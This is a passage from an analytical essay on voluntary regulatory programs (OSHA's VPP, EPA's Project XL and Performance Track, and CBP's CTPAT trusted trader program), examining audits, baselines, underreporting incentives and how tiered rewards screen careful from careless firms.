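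The auditors learned this from interviews and inspection records. Five sites had withdrawn, five had gone on conditional status, and three were still waiting for OSHA to finish its investigation. The other 17 stayed in the program until their next scheduled review. One had three fatal accidents in five years. Another kept its Star grade after receiving ten citations related to a death, including seven for serious violations and one for discrepancies in its injury logs.

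In 2007, 12 percent of VPP sites had at least one three-year injury rate above their industry's average. One reported a rate of 10.0 when its industry's average was 2.4. Another had been above average in each of the four previous years and was still a Star site. OSHA's national office didn't require its regions to report what they did about such cases. Two regions also tried shorter reviews that covered only one or two of the four elements then required. GAO estimated that almost 10 percent of sites had one of these reviews between 2000 and 2006. OSHA later stopped using the shorter reviews.

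Growth made these weaknesses more serious. Membership rose from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008, and OSHA gave each region a target for new sites. GAO warned that the expansion took staff away from ensuring that other workplaces obeyed the law, which is the work that inspection relief is supposed to free them to do.

Four years later, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) examined the 1,834 member sites under federal OSHA during fiscal year 2012. The auditors classed 236, or 13 percent, as not fully protecting their workers. Of these, 157 had injury rates above their industry's average for the past two or three years. The other 79 had received citations for serious, repeated or willful violations since October 2008, after accidents, complaints or referrals. OSHA visited or planned to visit about a third of the 79, and 55 stayed in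 the program with no change in status.

OSHA's policy allowed a site with high injury rates to remain in VPP for up to six years. OSHA needed three years of figures, or four for a small site, to establish that the rates were too high, and the site then had two years to reduce them. The auditors didn't report how long such sites actually stayed. The current manual keeps the three-year average and the two-year plan, so a large site with high rates could still stay for about five years.

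The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General also found that 200 sites appeared overdue for a review, though OSHA explained some of these cases. OSHA could not say exactly how many members the programs had. Its national office and ten regions kept separate databases, which gave totals between 1,743 and 1,859.

OSHA agreed to act on the recommendations of both audits but disputed the 13 percent figure. It counted only sites whose three-year injury rates were above average, about 6 percent of members, and said it had followed its policy in most of those cases. It also said that injury rates were one of many factors in its reviews, that they fluctuate, especially at small sites, and that most members had exemplary safety systems. In May 2013, it had also ordered its regions to mark a site as inactive within ten days when a death or catastrophe led to an inspection.

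The point about fluctuation is partly right. Suppose the industry average is 3 injuries per 100 workers a year and a member's true rate is half that. If it has 145 workers, the 2008 median for VPP sites, it has less than a 1 percent chance of exceeding the average over three years through bad luck. With 50 workers, the chance is about 8 percent. In 2008, 39 percent of members had 100 workers or fewer. If those averaged 50, luck alone would put about 3 percent of all members above their industry average, or half of OSHA's 6 percent. The rest probably did have a problem, and luck explains even less than this because OSHA makes allowances in its injury test.

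The 4 percent of members with citations doesn't show how common violations were either. OSHA does no routine inspections at member sites. It found these violations only because someone had died, been badly hurt or complained, so the figure leaves out members that had bad valves but no accident or complaint.

### Why "half the industry average" proves so little

When GAO asked how OSHA judged the program's success, officials said that members' injury rates were about half their industries' averages. By 2012, OSHA was telling Congress that they were 52 percent below average. Sites need a below-average rate to join, so some of this difference existed before they joined, and in a simple case all of it could have.

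Suppose that sites' injury rates in an industry are spread evenly from 0 to 8 per 100 workers, so the average is 4. If a program admits only sites below that average, all eligible sites are equally likely to join, and membership changes nothing, members' rates will be spread evenly from 0 to 4. Their average will be 2, which is 50 percent below the industry's. Real injury rates aren't spread so evenly, but the selection effect can clearly be large enough to account for the whole difference. The removal rules add to it, because sites whose rates climb may leave the program, and their injuries then drop out of the members' average.

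After GAO recommended an evaluation in 2004, OSHA hired the polling company Gallup, which sent a questionnaire to all 834 member sites under federal OSHA at the time. Forty-six percent responded, but only 34 percent completed it. Nobody checked the injury figures the sites supplied, and the study did not account for other factors that might have changed their rates. Two-thirds of the report was about members' outreach and mentoring of other companies. GAO judged the findings unreliable. OSHA officials acknowledged the study's limitations but said in 2009 that they had no plans for another evaluation because they considered the low injury rates sufficient evidence.

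A better study would compare members with similar sites outside the program. GAO noted that OSHA had not done this. OSHA's delays in processing applications might have supplied a comparison group. In fiscal year 2012, one regional office took an average of 687 days to start processing an application, while the average across all regions was about three months. Researchers could compare applicants that got in quickly with applicants still waiting elsewhere. Both groups had chosen to apply and believed they could pass, so a difference in their later injury rates would be better evidence that membership itself had an effect. This comparison would miss any improvements that sites made to qualify, and it would still depend on honest injury logs.

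### The temptation to leave injuries off the log

A site can pass the entry test by hiding only a few injuries. The site with 145 workers described earlier, in an industry with an average rate of 3, would fail with 15 recorded cases in three years, because its rate would be about 3.4. With 13 cases, its rate would be just under 3 and it would pass. It would only have to leave out two injuries, perhaps by calling a sprain first aid or asking an injured worker to take a day's holiday. This takes a careless firm almost no effort, whereas an honest firm with the same 15 injuries fails the test.

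Managers can lower a site's reported injury rate without falsifying records themselves. If they let workers know that the site's Star flag depends on a low rate, workers may not report a hurt wrist because they don't want to let their colleagues down. Some employees of VPP sites told GAO that management used the injury-rate requirement to pressure them not to report injuries.

Reviewers can catch this by comparing the log with workers' medical records, but they need written permission from OSHA's national office to see them. GAO found that, in almost 80 percent of cases, the regions had not obtained it before the visit. The 2026 manual makes regional administrators responsible for getting this permission when reviewers need it. The manual also allows bonuses tied to low injury numbers, as long as they don't discourage reporting. That condition seems hard to enforce, because such bonuses also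 reward people for not reporting injuries.

Both audits found that the injury figures OSHA held were unreliable. GAO compared the rates sites had reported with the rates in OSHA's onsite reviews for the same periods, and they differed at 35 percent of the sites with usable data. One site had reported a rate of zero when the reviewers found 1.7. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General compared the figures held by OSHA's national office with the onsite review reports for 63 sites that were not chosen to be representative. The rates differed by half or more at 38 of them, or 60 percent.

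The auditors' comparison began with figures that OSHA staff had compiled from members' yearly reports. When the auditors checked this compilation against the reports themselves, the rates differed by half or more at 31 of 69 sites. Many of the errors therefore probably arose inside OSHA, and officials attributed some to timing, so the audit didn't show that 60 percent of members were cheating. It also doesn't show whether the errors mostly raised or lowered the rates. Whatever their cause, they made the 52 percent figure unreliable.

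Under-recording can also make the program look worse than it is. A site that joins and encourages its workers to report injuries may record more of them, even as it becomes safer. Injury rates would then understate the benefit for the most honest members.

Deaths are much harder to hide. GAO's figures imply that member sites had roughly 700,000 workers on average between 2003 and 2008, so 32 deaths in less than six years is about one death a year per 100,000 workers, compared with about four or five nationally. The comparison is crude, because the national figure includes farms, fishing boats and long-haul trucking, and GAO warned that its list of deaths might be incomplete. Still, it suggests that members were safer than the average American workplace, though it can't show whether joining made them safer.

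### The case for the program, and its expansion

Supporters mostly point to changes that injury rates don't capture. Employees told GAO that management, workers and OSHA worked together more closely, and at one site the program had resolved several safety problems that workers had been trying to get fixed for years. Companies cited higher productivity and lower insurance premiums. The US Postal Service mentioned the cost of accidents, which the National Safety Council put at about $39,000 each in 2007.

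The anecdote about the long-standing safety problems is the best sign that VPP itself improves safety, because it describes a change. The savings are a weaker argument for the program, because if preventing accidents saves money, a sensible firm should do it without a VPP flag. VPP may draw managers' attention to savings they have overlooked, but a careless firm could discover them too, so a firm's interest in the savings doesn't show whether it is careful.

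Other employees feared that sites would let standards slip after the review, and the cases in both audits partly support this fear. Exempting members from inspections can also do harm if inspections would have made them safer. Researchers at the business schools of Harvard and Berkeley have found that OSHA inspections produce lasting reductions in injuries. A careful firm may lose little by going without inspections, but a member that has become careless loses a useful check while keeping its VPP flag.

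OSHA said in a request for public comments that VPP "has stretched OSHA resources" and made it harder to ensure the quality of applicants' safety systems, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA seeks comment on ways to modernize and improve VPP*. The Department of Labor nevertheless announced in July 2025 that it would expand the program as part of a new initiative to encourage employers to audit themselves, Safety+Health reported. The department's press release presented avoiding routine inspections as one of the benefits for businesses. But OSHA expects fewer applications than before, according to an April 2026 notice about the program's paperwork reposted by Govly, a site that lists government notices.

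The 2026 manual also adds an Elite honor for members with at least 15 consecutive years at the Star grade and an Emeritus honor for former members that had at least 25. These honors give long-standing members another reason to protect their record, which could lead them to work more safely or to underreport injuries.

The manual bases VPP on a general passage of the 1970 workplace safety law that encourages employers and workers to reduce hazards. OSHA can rewrite the terms by issuing a new directive, as it did in 2026, so a firm deciding whether to spend a year building a safety system can't be sure the reward will stay the same.

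## Flexible rules as the reward: EPA's Project XL and Performance Track

Members of OSHA's VPP keep all their legal duties and are exempt only from routine inspections. Under Project XL, short for "excellence and leadership", EPA offered to change the duties themselves. A plant would get relief from a particular requirement, such as getting a new permit each time it altered a production line, in return for "superior environmental performance" on terms worked out with neighbors, local officials and environmental groups.

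This was worth a great deal to some firms. Intel constantly changes its chip-making equipment. Under its XL agreement, it accepted a limit on emissions from a whole site and avoided 30 to 50 permit reviews a year, according to *Project XL*, an account by Lund, the EPA official who managed the program. A late permit can cost a chip maker millions of dollars in lost production, far more than most inspections would.

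### From proposal to signed agreement

EPA listed eight criteria for judging proposals:

- Environmental results better than the plant would achieve by complying with current and reasonably foreseeable rules.
- Lower costs or less paperwork.
- Support from stakeholders, such as neighbors, local governments and environmental groups.
- Innovation, preferably by preventing pollution instead of capturing it afterwards.
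- Transferability, meaning that EPA could use the idea elsewhere.
- Technical, administrative and financial feasibility.
- Monitoring and reporting that the public could follow.
- No shifting of risk onto workers or particular communities.

EPA reserved the right to reject a project that met all eight criteria. If it accepted a proposal, it allowed six months for the firm to negotiate a Final Project Agreement with EPA, the state environmental agency and the stakeholders. EPA then published the draft for comment, and the agreement took effect only if the firm, the state and EPA all signed.

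EPA did test for carelessness in one part of this process, by checking each applicant's compliance record and generally turning away plants that were the subject of an enforcement action. But this check could exclude only firms whose violations inspectors had already found.

The most important criterion, better environmental results, was also the vaguest. EPA and White House staff had put the program together quickly, under pressure from a new Republican majority in Congress that wanted to cut regulation. They knew that measuring a plant's improvement would be difficult and left the problem to the negotiators, who ran into it almost at once.

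### 3M's tape plant

3M's proposal for its tape factory in Hutchinson, Minnesota, was among the first eight that President Clinton announced in November 1995. The factory coats film with adhesives dissolved in solvents, which evaporate as volatile organic compounds (VOCs). These help form smog, and some are toxic. The fullest account is by Wiessner (2002), in *Regulatory Innovation*. She was a lawyer for a Minnesota environmental group that took part in the talks and thought the experiment was worth the risk if it had adequate safeguards.

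Between 1989 and 1995, 3M cut the plant's VOC emissions from 18,453 to 2,307 tons a year while output rose by 67 percent. The law required pollution controls on only four of the plant's thirteen coating lines, and 3M had fitted them to eight more by choice. As a result, the plant emitted about 7 percent of the roughly 33,000 tons its permit allowed.

3M asked for one permit to replace 22. It would cap the whole plant's VOC emissions at 4,500 tons a year for ten years, and managers could change production lines without amending the permit as long as the total stayed under the cap. In return, 3M would publish its emissions online, bring in outside auditors and keep toxic emissions below the state's health thresholds. It would also accept limits on old production lines that the law had exempted.

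The proposed limit was 86 percent below what the law allowed but almost twice what the plant had emitted the year before. 3M and the state agency considered it superior performance, but the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a national environmental group, disagreed. NRDC had fought over the same issue in the 1980s, when EPA said that an emissions trade at a fuel terminal in Ohio would reduce pollution. NRDC showed that the reduction existed only on paper and that actual emissions would rise.

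3M's best argument was that it could legally switch off its voluntary controls, and the plant would then emit about 17,000 tons a year. But 3M had installed them partly to save money on waste and partly because it had to publish its toxic emissions, and both reasons would still have applied outside the program. The 1995 figure wasn't a perfect baseline either, because the plant might grow. 3M projected emissions of 5,339 tons a year at full production with ordinary controls. State officials estimated that the law would allow about 3,300 tons by 2006 if it came to require the best available controls on every line, though they doubted it would before then, if at all.

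The two sides' underlying disagreement was about what a member would have done outside the program, which nobody can observe. 3M was also moving magnetic tape production to a new company, so even its own managers didn't know what half the plant would be making in a few years. The state's answer was to review the rules in 1998, 2001 and 2005 and lower the limit if necessary, but never raise it.

EPA and 3M then designed a test that calculated a baseline for each production line, allowed for some growth and gave some credit for past controls. According to Lund, the test was so complicated that it would have been hard to explain to the public, and 3M refused to make it enforceable. 3M feared that EPA could find the plant in violation even while the plant emitted far less than ordinary rules allowed. The plant needed a permit soon, and the company withdrew after more than a year of talks.

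A similar limit had already worked at another 3M tape plant, in St. Paul. In 1993 the state capped the plant's VOC emissions at 4,600 tons a year, which was below what the law allowed and less than half of what the plant had emitted in 1991. The permit saved 3M more than 1,500 hours of paperwork and the state more than 700, and it didn't require EPA to waive any federal rule. Hutchinson was harder because 3M had already made the big cuts there before it asked for flexible rules.

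### The baseline rule of 1997

EPA settled the question in April 1997 with a two-step test. First, a project had to perform at least as well as a baseline. EPA would set the baseline at the plant's actual emissions or the emissions that future rules would allow, whichever was lower. The baseline included voluntary controls already in place, except in unusual circumstances. EPA could calculate it per unit of output, so that a plant wouldn't fail just because it was producing more. Second, EPA judged whether the project was truly superior, considering the size of the improvement, the reduction in risk, the concerns of stakeholders and the plant's record of leadership.

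EPA had a sensible reason for counting voluntary controls. If a firm could claim credit for them, it would have a "bank account" to draw on, and pollution could rise under a program that promised to reduce it. But the rule also made it harder for plants that had already cleaned up to enter the program.

Suppose the law allows two plants to emit 1,000 tons a year each. The careful one emits 200 because it installed controls years ago, and the careless one emits 900. A $1 million device that removes 80 percent of a plant's emissions would cut 720 tons at the careless plant but only 160 at the careful one, even if it worked equally well on emissions that were already fairly clean. The careful plant would pay four and a half times as much per ton cut. Because EPA wanted larger improvements from firms that asked for more flexibility, the careless plant could get more flexibility for the same money.

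If EPA had used the legal limit instead, the careful plant could have joined without changing anything. It could even have doubled its emissions while keeping a promise to stay under 400 tons. The careless plant would have had to invest. This baseline selects for careful firms but gives them no reason to improve. A baseline of actual emissions forces every member to improve, but it makes joining cheapest for the firms that have done the least. 3M's and EPA's baselines were each reasonable for a different purpose.

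EPA recognized part of the problem. In its 1997 notice, it conceded that plants without voluntary controls should find it much easier to show large improvements, and it invited "today's average performers" to apply alongside environmental leaders. Lund argues that leading firms wanted new ways of working that would give them a competitive advantage, and weren't joining to install more filters anyway. EPA also made some exceptions. At a Weyerhaeuser pulp mill, it chose the baseline years so that the company could count some earlier voluntary measures.

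A better compromise might have been to compare each plant with others in its industry. This would have given credit to plants that had already cleaned up, but not to those that merely obeyed a lax permit. EPA used typical industry practice as a baseline for new plants and expansions, unless future rules would be stricter, but not for existing operations. Hutchinson would have been difficult to compare with other plants because it made many kinds of tape and tried out new products for the rest of 3M.

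A regulator that asked AI developers for "superior safety" would face the same dispute about the baseline, with less evidence to settle it, because safety is harder to track than the solvent a company buys, recovers and burns.

### An agreement that succeeded

Like 3M, Andersen, which makes windows and doors at Bayport, Minnesota, had cut its emissions far below its legal limits before it applied and had expected credit for this. But it asked for much less than 3M, in the end seeking relief from only two federal rules. It explained how the relief would help it switch to cleaner products and processes, an explanation EPA had begun to ask for in 1997. Andersen signed its agreement in June 1999.

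The agreement used a ratio of pollution to output, with several tiers, alongside commitments on total emissions. Andersen's advisory committee of local people and other interested groups helped design the tiers and the rules for reporting and enforcing them. A ratio avoids some of the trouble 3M had in forecasting production, because a plant can grow without appearing to become dirtier. It needs other limits too, since a plant that doubles its output at the same ratio also doubles its pollution.

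The committee included people who had opposed Andersen. Partly because of the committee's concerns, the company agreed to keep toxic emissions within the state's draft health guidelines and began to handle odor complaints more systematically. The committee also planned to have a neutral consultant audit the project halfway through the permit. Andersen expected its final permit in the summer of 2001, more than four years after it had started. Wiessner had hoped to compare emissions before and after the Minnesota projects, but none had begun operating in time, so she could not say whether they had reduced pollution.

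The drug company Merck agreed to a limit on emissions from its plant in Virginia, with monitoring and reporting duties that become stricter as emissions approach the limit. A plant that stays well below the limit has little paperwork. This reward depends on the plant's emissions each year, not just on what it promised when it joined.

### Sorting by size and patience

EPA had hoped to reach its goal of fifty projects within two years. By April 1997, almost two years after it invited the first proposals, it had approved three, proposed to approve a fourth and was developing ten more. In early 2000, Lund reported that EPA had reached its goal, with about fifty projects "in the formal pipeline", but that count included projects still under negotiation, and only seven had been operating for more than a year.

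Minnesota's results were worse. The state passed its own law in 1996 to support the program and asked EPA to let it run XL projects. It gave up in 2000, after almost five years of talks, without having issued any XL permits.

Wiessner estimates that 3M, state officials and stakeholders spent thousands of hours negotiating the Hutchinson permit. At least five EPA offices, each with its own priorities, reviewed every project. After 3M's proposal failed, many Minnesota companies decided that applying was too risky and expensive, and only two others went ahead with proposals.

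Negotiating costs about the same for any plant, but larger plants usually save more. Suppose, for illustration, that reaching an agreement costs $500,000. Weyerhaeuser reported saving $376,000 a year by recovering a waste product and filing fewer reports, so it would recover the cost in about 16 months, even without counting the $10 million in future investment it expected to avoid. Witco, a chemical company, expected to save $800,000 over five years and would need just over three years. A plant that saved a tenth as much as Weyerhaeuser would need 13 years, longer than the ten-year permit that 3M had proposed. If only half of all negotiations succeeded, the average cost per agreement would double, and so would these periods.

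The fixed cost of negotiation is about the same for careful and careless firms, so it separates large plants from small ones, and if it is high enough nobody joins. A careful firm may save a little because it keeps better records and has less to hide. Andersen and other applicants were slow to share information with regulators because they feared it would be used against them. But a firm with nothing terrible to hide can have the same fear, and a large, careless company can afford good lawyers.

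Delay also put off the firms that had most to gain, and a firm's willingness to wait didn't show that it was careful. Many applicants mainly wanted to get products to market faster, but they had to wait years for that benefit. U.S. Filter, which recycles hazardous waste in Minnesota, proposed to recover hydrochloric acid for its customers. Its largest customer for the service bought its own equipment instead of waiting for EPA, and U.S. Filter dropped that half of its proposal.

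EPA did become faster. In 1999 it published guides for applicants and its own staff, and it began to discuss ideas informally before firms wrote full proposals. One project, the redevelopment of an old steel mill site in Atlanta, went from first discussions to a signed agreement on its first phase in eight months. Smaller requests were also easier to approve, as Andersen found. But the program was meant to test bold ideas, and the costs of negotiating discouraged them.

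### Relief that EPA could not guarantee

Congress never passed a law authorizing Project XL, so EPA could change its own regulations, permits and procedures but could not waive requirements written into statutes such as the Clean Air Act. Vice President Gore had described the program as throwing away the rule book, which EPA had no power to do. Members of Congress introduced bills to create a legal basis for such agreements, but by early 2000 none had passed.

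At first, EPA planned to provide some of the relief by not enforcing certain rules against participants. But US environmental laws let private citizens sue polluters, so a company that broke a rule with EPA's approval could still have faced a lawsuit from its neighbors. EPA therefore began to write each plant's new terms into a permit or a regulation that applied only to that site. Opponents could still challenge EPA or the project in court, but they could no longer sue the company for breaking the rules those terms replaced.

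The Final Project Agreement itself was not legally binding. It listed the firm's voluntary commitments and described the enforceable ones. If the firm missed a voluntary commitment, EPA could end the project and return the plant to the ordinary rules, but it could not impose a fine. This is a fairly weak penalty, because a careless firm ends up no worse off than if it had never joined, apart from the money it spent on negotiating.

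### EPA's case for the program, and its critics'

Lund reports that three projects in 1997 and 1998 eliminated 20,853 tons of common air pollutants such as sulfur dioxide, and 2,636 tons of VOCs. They also saved about a billion gallons of water by reusing it. Participants met or exceeded their commitments, and she concludes that their financial gains were far greater than the cost of negotiating and carrying out the agreements.

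EPA calculated the emission reductions by subtracting actual emissions from each project's baseline, so the totals are reliable only if the baselines are. If its legal limit had been the baseline, the Hutchinson plant could have claimed to eliminate about 30,000 tons of VOCs a year without changing anything. The financial results cover only firms that completed the process, so they leave out companies like 3M, which paid for a long negotiation and got nothing.

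Lund's strongest evidence concerns what EPA learned. Weyerhaeuser's project let the agency test two ways of complying that it later included in its national rule for pulp and paper mills. EPA also adopted one of 3M's ideas in its rule for magnetic tape factories, even though 3M's Hutchinson project had failed, and it allowed drug manufacturers to make some production changes without separate approval after trying this at Merck. These gains don't depend on whether the participants were unusually careful. An experiment at an average plant may even be more useful, because most plants that must follow the rule are average.

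Critics described the early program as a "regulatory free-for-all" with vague goals. NRDC said that all but one of the proposals it had examined would increase some emissions in exchange for other benefits. Critics also complained about the stakeholder groups, which the companies assembled. 3M's local group included the mayor, retired 3M employees and a chamber of commerce representative, in a town where the plant employed about 1,800 people. A second group, which advised the state, had more varied members, but 3M and the agencies excluded both groups from the last four months of negotiations.

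EPA said it couldn't run the stakeholder groups itself without triggering a federal law on advisory committees. It let each company and its stakeholders decide whether their group would have a veto. If a group used its veto, EPA would generally reject the project. A company that expected objections therefore had good reason not to offer a veto, so groups were more likely to have one when they had less to object to.

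### Performance Track

By early 2000, Lund was suggesting that EPA could use its XL experience to draw up a standard list of flexible arrangements and offer them to good performers. Performance Track, which opened that June, was closer to this approach. Every plant that met the standard entry terms got the same package of rewards, rather than negotiating its own rules.

A standard package made joining much easier, so smaller and less patient firms could take part. But it also limited the reward, since EPA could only offer what it was willing to give every member. When the benefits are this modest, firms that would have to spend a lot to qualify will usually stay out, so the members will mostly be firms that find the requirements easy. That is useful if only careful firms find them easy. But a careless company with a large environmental department can produce the documents for a management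 system, just as it can do outreach.

The baseline problem also came up again, because members chose their own goals. A plant that was already planning to replace an old boiler could promise the energy savings it expected from the new one, meet its goal, and report a real improvement that would have happened anyway.

These terms help explain why Coglianese and Nash found that members stood out mostly for their taste for outreach. A program that requires outreach and rewards it with publicity appeals most to firms that like both. Such firms may also be cleaner than average, but joining is weak evidence that they are.

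Performance Track members had less security than XL participants, whose terms were written into their own permits or rules. The memorandum that halted the program came eight weeks after a new president took office, and plants partway through their three-year goals lost the rewards however well they were doing.

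## Faster customs clearance as the reward: trusted trader programs

EPA had few valuable rewards to offer every member of Performance Track. Customs agencies can offer more, because port delays cost even careful companies money. In a trusted trader program, a customs agency promises faster clearance to companies that protect their cargo against smugglers and terrorists.

### Thirty thousand containers a day

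More than 11 million containers arrived by ship at US seaports in fiscal year 2007, or about 30,000 a day, according to GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2008). Customs officers can't open them all without bringing trade to a halt. Each container passes between truckers, warehouses, port terminals and a ship, and each handover gives someone a chance to hide something inside. Nobody was known to have moved a weapon of mass destruction in a shipping container, but criminals had used containers to smuggle weapons, people and drugs. In a 2002 simulation sponsored by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, smuggled weapons closed every US seaport for 12 days, at an estimated cost of $58 billion.

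US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses software to score the risk of each arriving shipment, and its officers focus on the shipments with high scores. The software works from shipping data, which can't show whether a warehouse guard in another country really checks who enters the yard. So CBP, like OSHA, can't directly see how much effort firms put into safety, and much of that effort takes place outside its jurisdiction.

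CBP started the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT) in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks. By August 2025 it had almost 11,000 members, about 30 percent of them importers. The others included truckers, customs brokers, shipping lines and foreign manufacturers. Members accounted for more than 51 percent of US imports by value in fiscal year 2023, according to GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026).

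Congress put the program into law in 2006, so CBP can't end it by memorandum the way EPA ended Performance Track. The law requires CBP to give benefits to members that pass its checks, but leaves the agency a lot of freedom to choose those benefits.

### From application to suspension

GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2017) sets out the process in five steps:

1. The company sends CBP a security profile, in which it compares its own practices with CBP's minimum criteria for its type of business. It also agrees to let CBP check them.
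2. CBP looks into the company's history of customs violations.
3. A CBP security specialist reviews the profile for gaps, and CBP approves or rejects the company within 90 days. Approval is called certification, and benefits can begin at this point.
4. A specialist visits the company to check that the profile is true, within a year if practicable. This is called validation. For an importer with a global supply chain, the specialist also visits at least one foreign partner, such as a supplier's factory.
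5. The company updates its profile every year, and CBP validates it again at least every four years.

The criteria include written rules for container seals, barriers around cargo yards and checks on new employees. Importers must also make sure their partners are members or meet the criteria. Importers therefore prefer to hire members, which leads some truckers and brokers to join.

An importer enters at Tier 1, where the law limits the reduction in its risk score to 20 percent of the high-risk threshold. It moves to Tier 2 if the validation shows that it meets the minimum criteria, and to Tier 3 if its security exceeds them. Its risk scores fall further at each tier. When CBP selects a member's shipment for examination, it moves the shipment to the front of the line if possible. Some importers can also take the rest of a shipment away while CBP examines one container. Under a 2002 law on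 anti-terrorism technology, Tier 3 importers can also apply for protection from legal liability, which is a kind of safe harbor.

CBP can suspend a member whose security falls short or remove it from the program, but the law doesn't require either.

### Why speed makes screening easier

In the worked example, relief from inspection was worth $10,000 a year to the careful firm and $55,000 to the careless one, so the entry test had to cost the careless firm more than 5.5 times as much as the careful one. Suppose the program also offers faster clearance that saves each firm $40,000 a year. Membership is now worth $50,000 to the careful firm and $95,000 to the careless one, so the test only has to cost the careless firm more than 1.9 times as much.

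Faster clearance also benefits careless firms that fake their way in. One that is never caught now gains 80 instead of 40. With a fine of 100, the agency would therefore have to catch 41 percent of fakers to deter them, up from 26 percent.

But the careful firm now gains 42 a year from joining instead of 2, so it will join even if the chance of the agency wrongly judging it a faker is as high as 28 percent, compared with 1.8 percent before. The agency's test only has to be about one and a half times as likely to flag a faker as to flag a careful firm. With inspection relief alone, it had to be about 14 times as likely. Fast clearance is therefore a good reward for an agency to offer when its checks are inaccurate, provided it also punishes the fakers it catches. If it only returns them to ordinary treatment, as a CTPAT suspension does, it has to catch 84 percent of them.

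Smugglers, unlike careless importers, can gain more from Tier 3 status than honest importers do. CBP has claimed that Tier 3 shipments are nine times less likely to be examined for security than those of non-members. Suppose the chance is 9 percent for non-members and 1 percent for Tier 3, and that each of a smuggler's shipments hides $1 million of drugs that an examination would find. Tier 3 status would then save the smuggler $80,000 per shipment in expected losses, and few honest importers would gain as much from speed. CBP therefore can't rely on the terms of its offer to keep smugglers out.

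### A ladder of tiers as a menu

Insurers can separate customers by offering several policies, and CTPAT's tiers can work the same way. Each importer decides how much to spend on security, and those that spend more can reach a higher tier with larger rewards.

In this example, Tier 2 saves any importer $30,000 a year and Tier 3 saves $50,000. The table shows what three invented importers would pay to reach each tier and their net gain.

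| Importer's existing security | Cost of Tier 2 | Net gain | Cost of Tier 3 | Net gain | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 10 | 20 | 22 | 28 | Tier 3 |
| Middling | 20 | 10 | 55 | −5 | Tier 2 |
| Weak | 40 | −10 | 100 | −50 | Stay out |

If CBP offered only Tier 3, the middling importer would stay out. If it offered only Tier 2, the strong importer would have no reason to do more than Tier 2 requires, and CBP couldn't tell the two apart. If CBP offers both, each importer's choice reveals its type, as long as CBP can tell real security from a good imitation.

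In practice, the tiers sort members less neatly. Tier 1 is mostly a waiting stage, since every member is due for validation. Importers can aim for Tier 3, but a specialist decides whether they get it. Of the 2,512 importers CBP had validated by the end of 2007, it had put 88 percent in Tier 2 and 9 percent in Tier 3, and had suspended or removed 2 percent.

Members that weren't importers, about half the total at the time, had no tiers to move up. They received all their benefits on certification, before anyone had visited them, because CBP couldn't think of anything more to offer them. Exporters have since gained access to the tiers.

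Some evidence suggests that security costs less for companies that already take it seriously. FreightWaves' *Many companies claim C-TPAT security program generates ROI*, an article about a member survey, reports that small companies new to security could face large costs compared with a big company that had invested in it for years. This difference helps CBP attract careful firms, but it also favors large ones.

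The survey also suggests that joining the program led companies to spend more on security. The median importer spent about $2,100 on security in the year before it joined, and the median among members was about $10,000. But companies may have had other reasons to spend more on security after 2001, and more spending doesn't always mean better security.

### How well CBP checks

In 2005, GAO's *Cargo Security* found that CBP gave members benefits before verifying their security, and that the verification was weak. The tiers were partly a response to this. CBP now withholds the larger benefits until an importer passes validation, although Tier 1 still rewards a company for its written claims about its security.

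In the European Union, a company applies to a national customs authority, which audits it before granting trusted trader status. The status is called authorized economic operator, a concept from the SAFE Framework, a set of standards that the World Customs Organization adopted in 2005. Applicants need a good customs record, reliable accounts and sound finances. They can choose a form of the status for simpler customs procedures, one for security, or both, so the program offers different kinds of reward rather than rising levels of the same one.

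A CTPAT validation is lighter than OSHA's week-long VPP review. In 2008, GAO reported that validation visits lasted 4 to 12 hours. CBP gave companies 30 days' notice and told them in advance what the specialist wanted to discuss.

GAO examined 25 validations in detail for the same review and found three other weaknesses:

- The specialists' electronic questionnaire recorded "no" for any question they left blank, so a "no" could mean either a security gap or a skipped question.
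- CBP considered it impractical to test members' security directly, but it didn't require specialists to use the results of members' own audits instead.
- CBP had no systematic way to find out whether members had made the improvements it asked for.

CBP agreed to fix these problems, and by 2016 GAO reported that the agency had a process for following up its recommendations. The visits may have become less thorough in another way. CBP's work plan for fiscal year 2025 includes virtual as well as in-person visits, and the member controls the camera during a virtual visit.

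CBP also tried using private inspectors. The Chinese government didn't let CBP staff validate suppliers in China, so importers that bought only from China couldn't rise above Tier 1. In 2007 CBP allowed importers that got at least 75 percent of their goods from China to hire one of 11 approved contractors to do the validation. Of 304 eligible members, 14 had shown interest by December and only one had gone through with it. Members didn't want to pay for the inspection or share business data with a contractor. The trial was only seven months old, but the low interest suggests these importers valued a higher tier less than CBP had hoped.

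Foreign customs agencies now do some of the checking. Under a *mutual recognition arrangement*, two agencies accept each other's validations and inspect each other's members less often. CBP had 11 of these arrangements at the end of fiscal year 2016. By July 2025 it had 19, covering 45 countries, counting the EU as one partner.

Mutual recognition makes membership more valuable to an honest exporter and saves CBP some foreign visits. But each agency then relies on checks it didn't make, so a lax partner can approve careless firms that the others will trust. The arrangements aren't binding, and CBP officers can still examine any shipment.

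### Whether members got faster clearance

According to CBP's benefits guide, Tier 3 members' shipments were nine times less likely than non-members' to undergo a security examination, and Tier 2 members' shipments were about three and a half times less likely. CBP told Congress in a budget document that members' imports were four to six times less likely to undergo a security or compliance examination.

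In 2017, GAO could not confirm these benefits. It analyzed CBP's figures for fiscal years 2011 to 2015, covering cargo that came by air, truck, ship and rail. Members' shipments did not consistently have fewer examinations, fewer holds or shorter processing times than other shipments, and Tier 2 members did not consistently do better than Tier 1 members. The results surprised the program's director and staff, who looked into the figures and found what appeared to be errors in the data or formulas. For example, the number of examinations on the southwest border in 2015 was wrong.

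GAO concluded that nobody could tell whether members had received the promised benefits. CBP had had the reporting tool since 2012 but had not regularly reviewed its data. CBP decided to replace the tool, and GAO later reported that the agency had acted on GAO's recommendations. GAO's 2026 review doesn't give new examination rates by tier, so CBP's claims remain the best-known figures.

The missing evidence matters because the tiers can screen importers only if the rewards rise with each tier. If Tier 3 saves an importer no more than Tier 2, the strong importer in the table has no reason to spend the extra 12. Doubts about the reward also tend to drive away careful firms first. Trade officials who spoke to GAO were generally positive about the program, though some asked for more benefits, so members probably saw some benefit.

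### Smuggling in members' cargo

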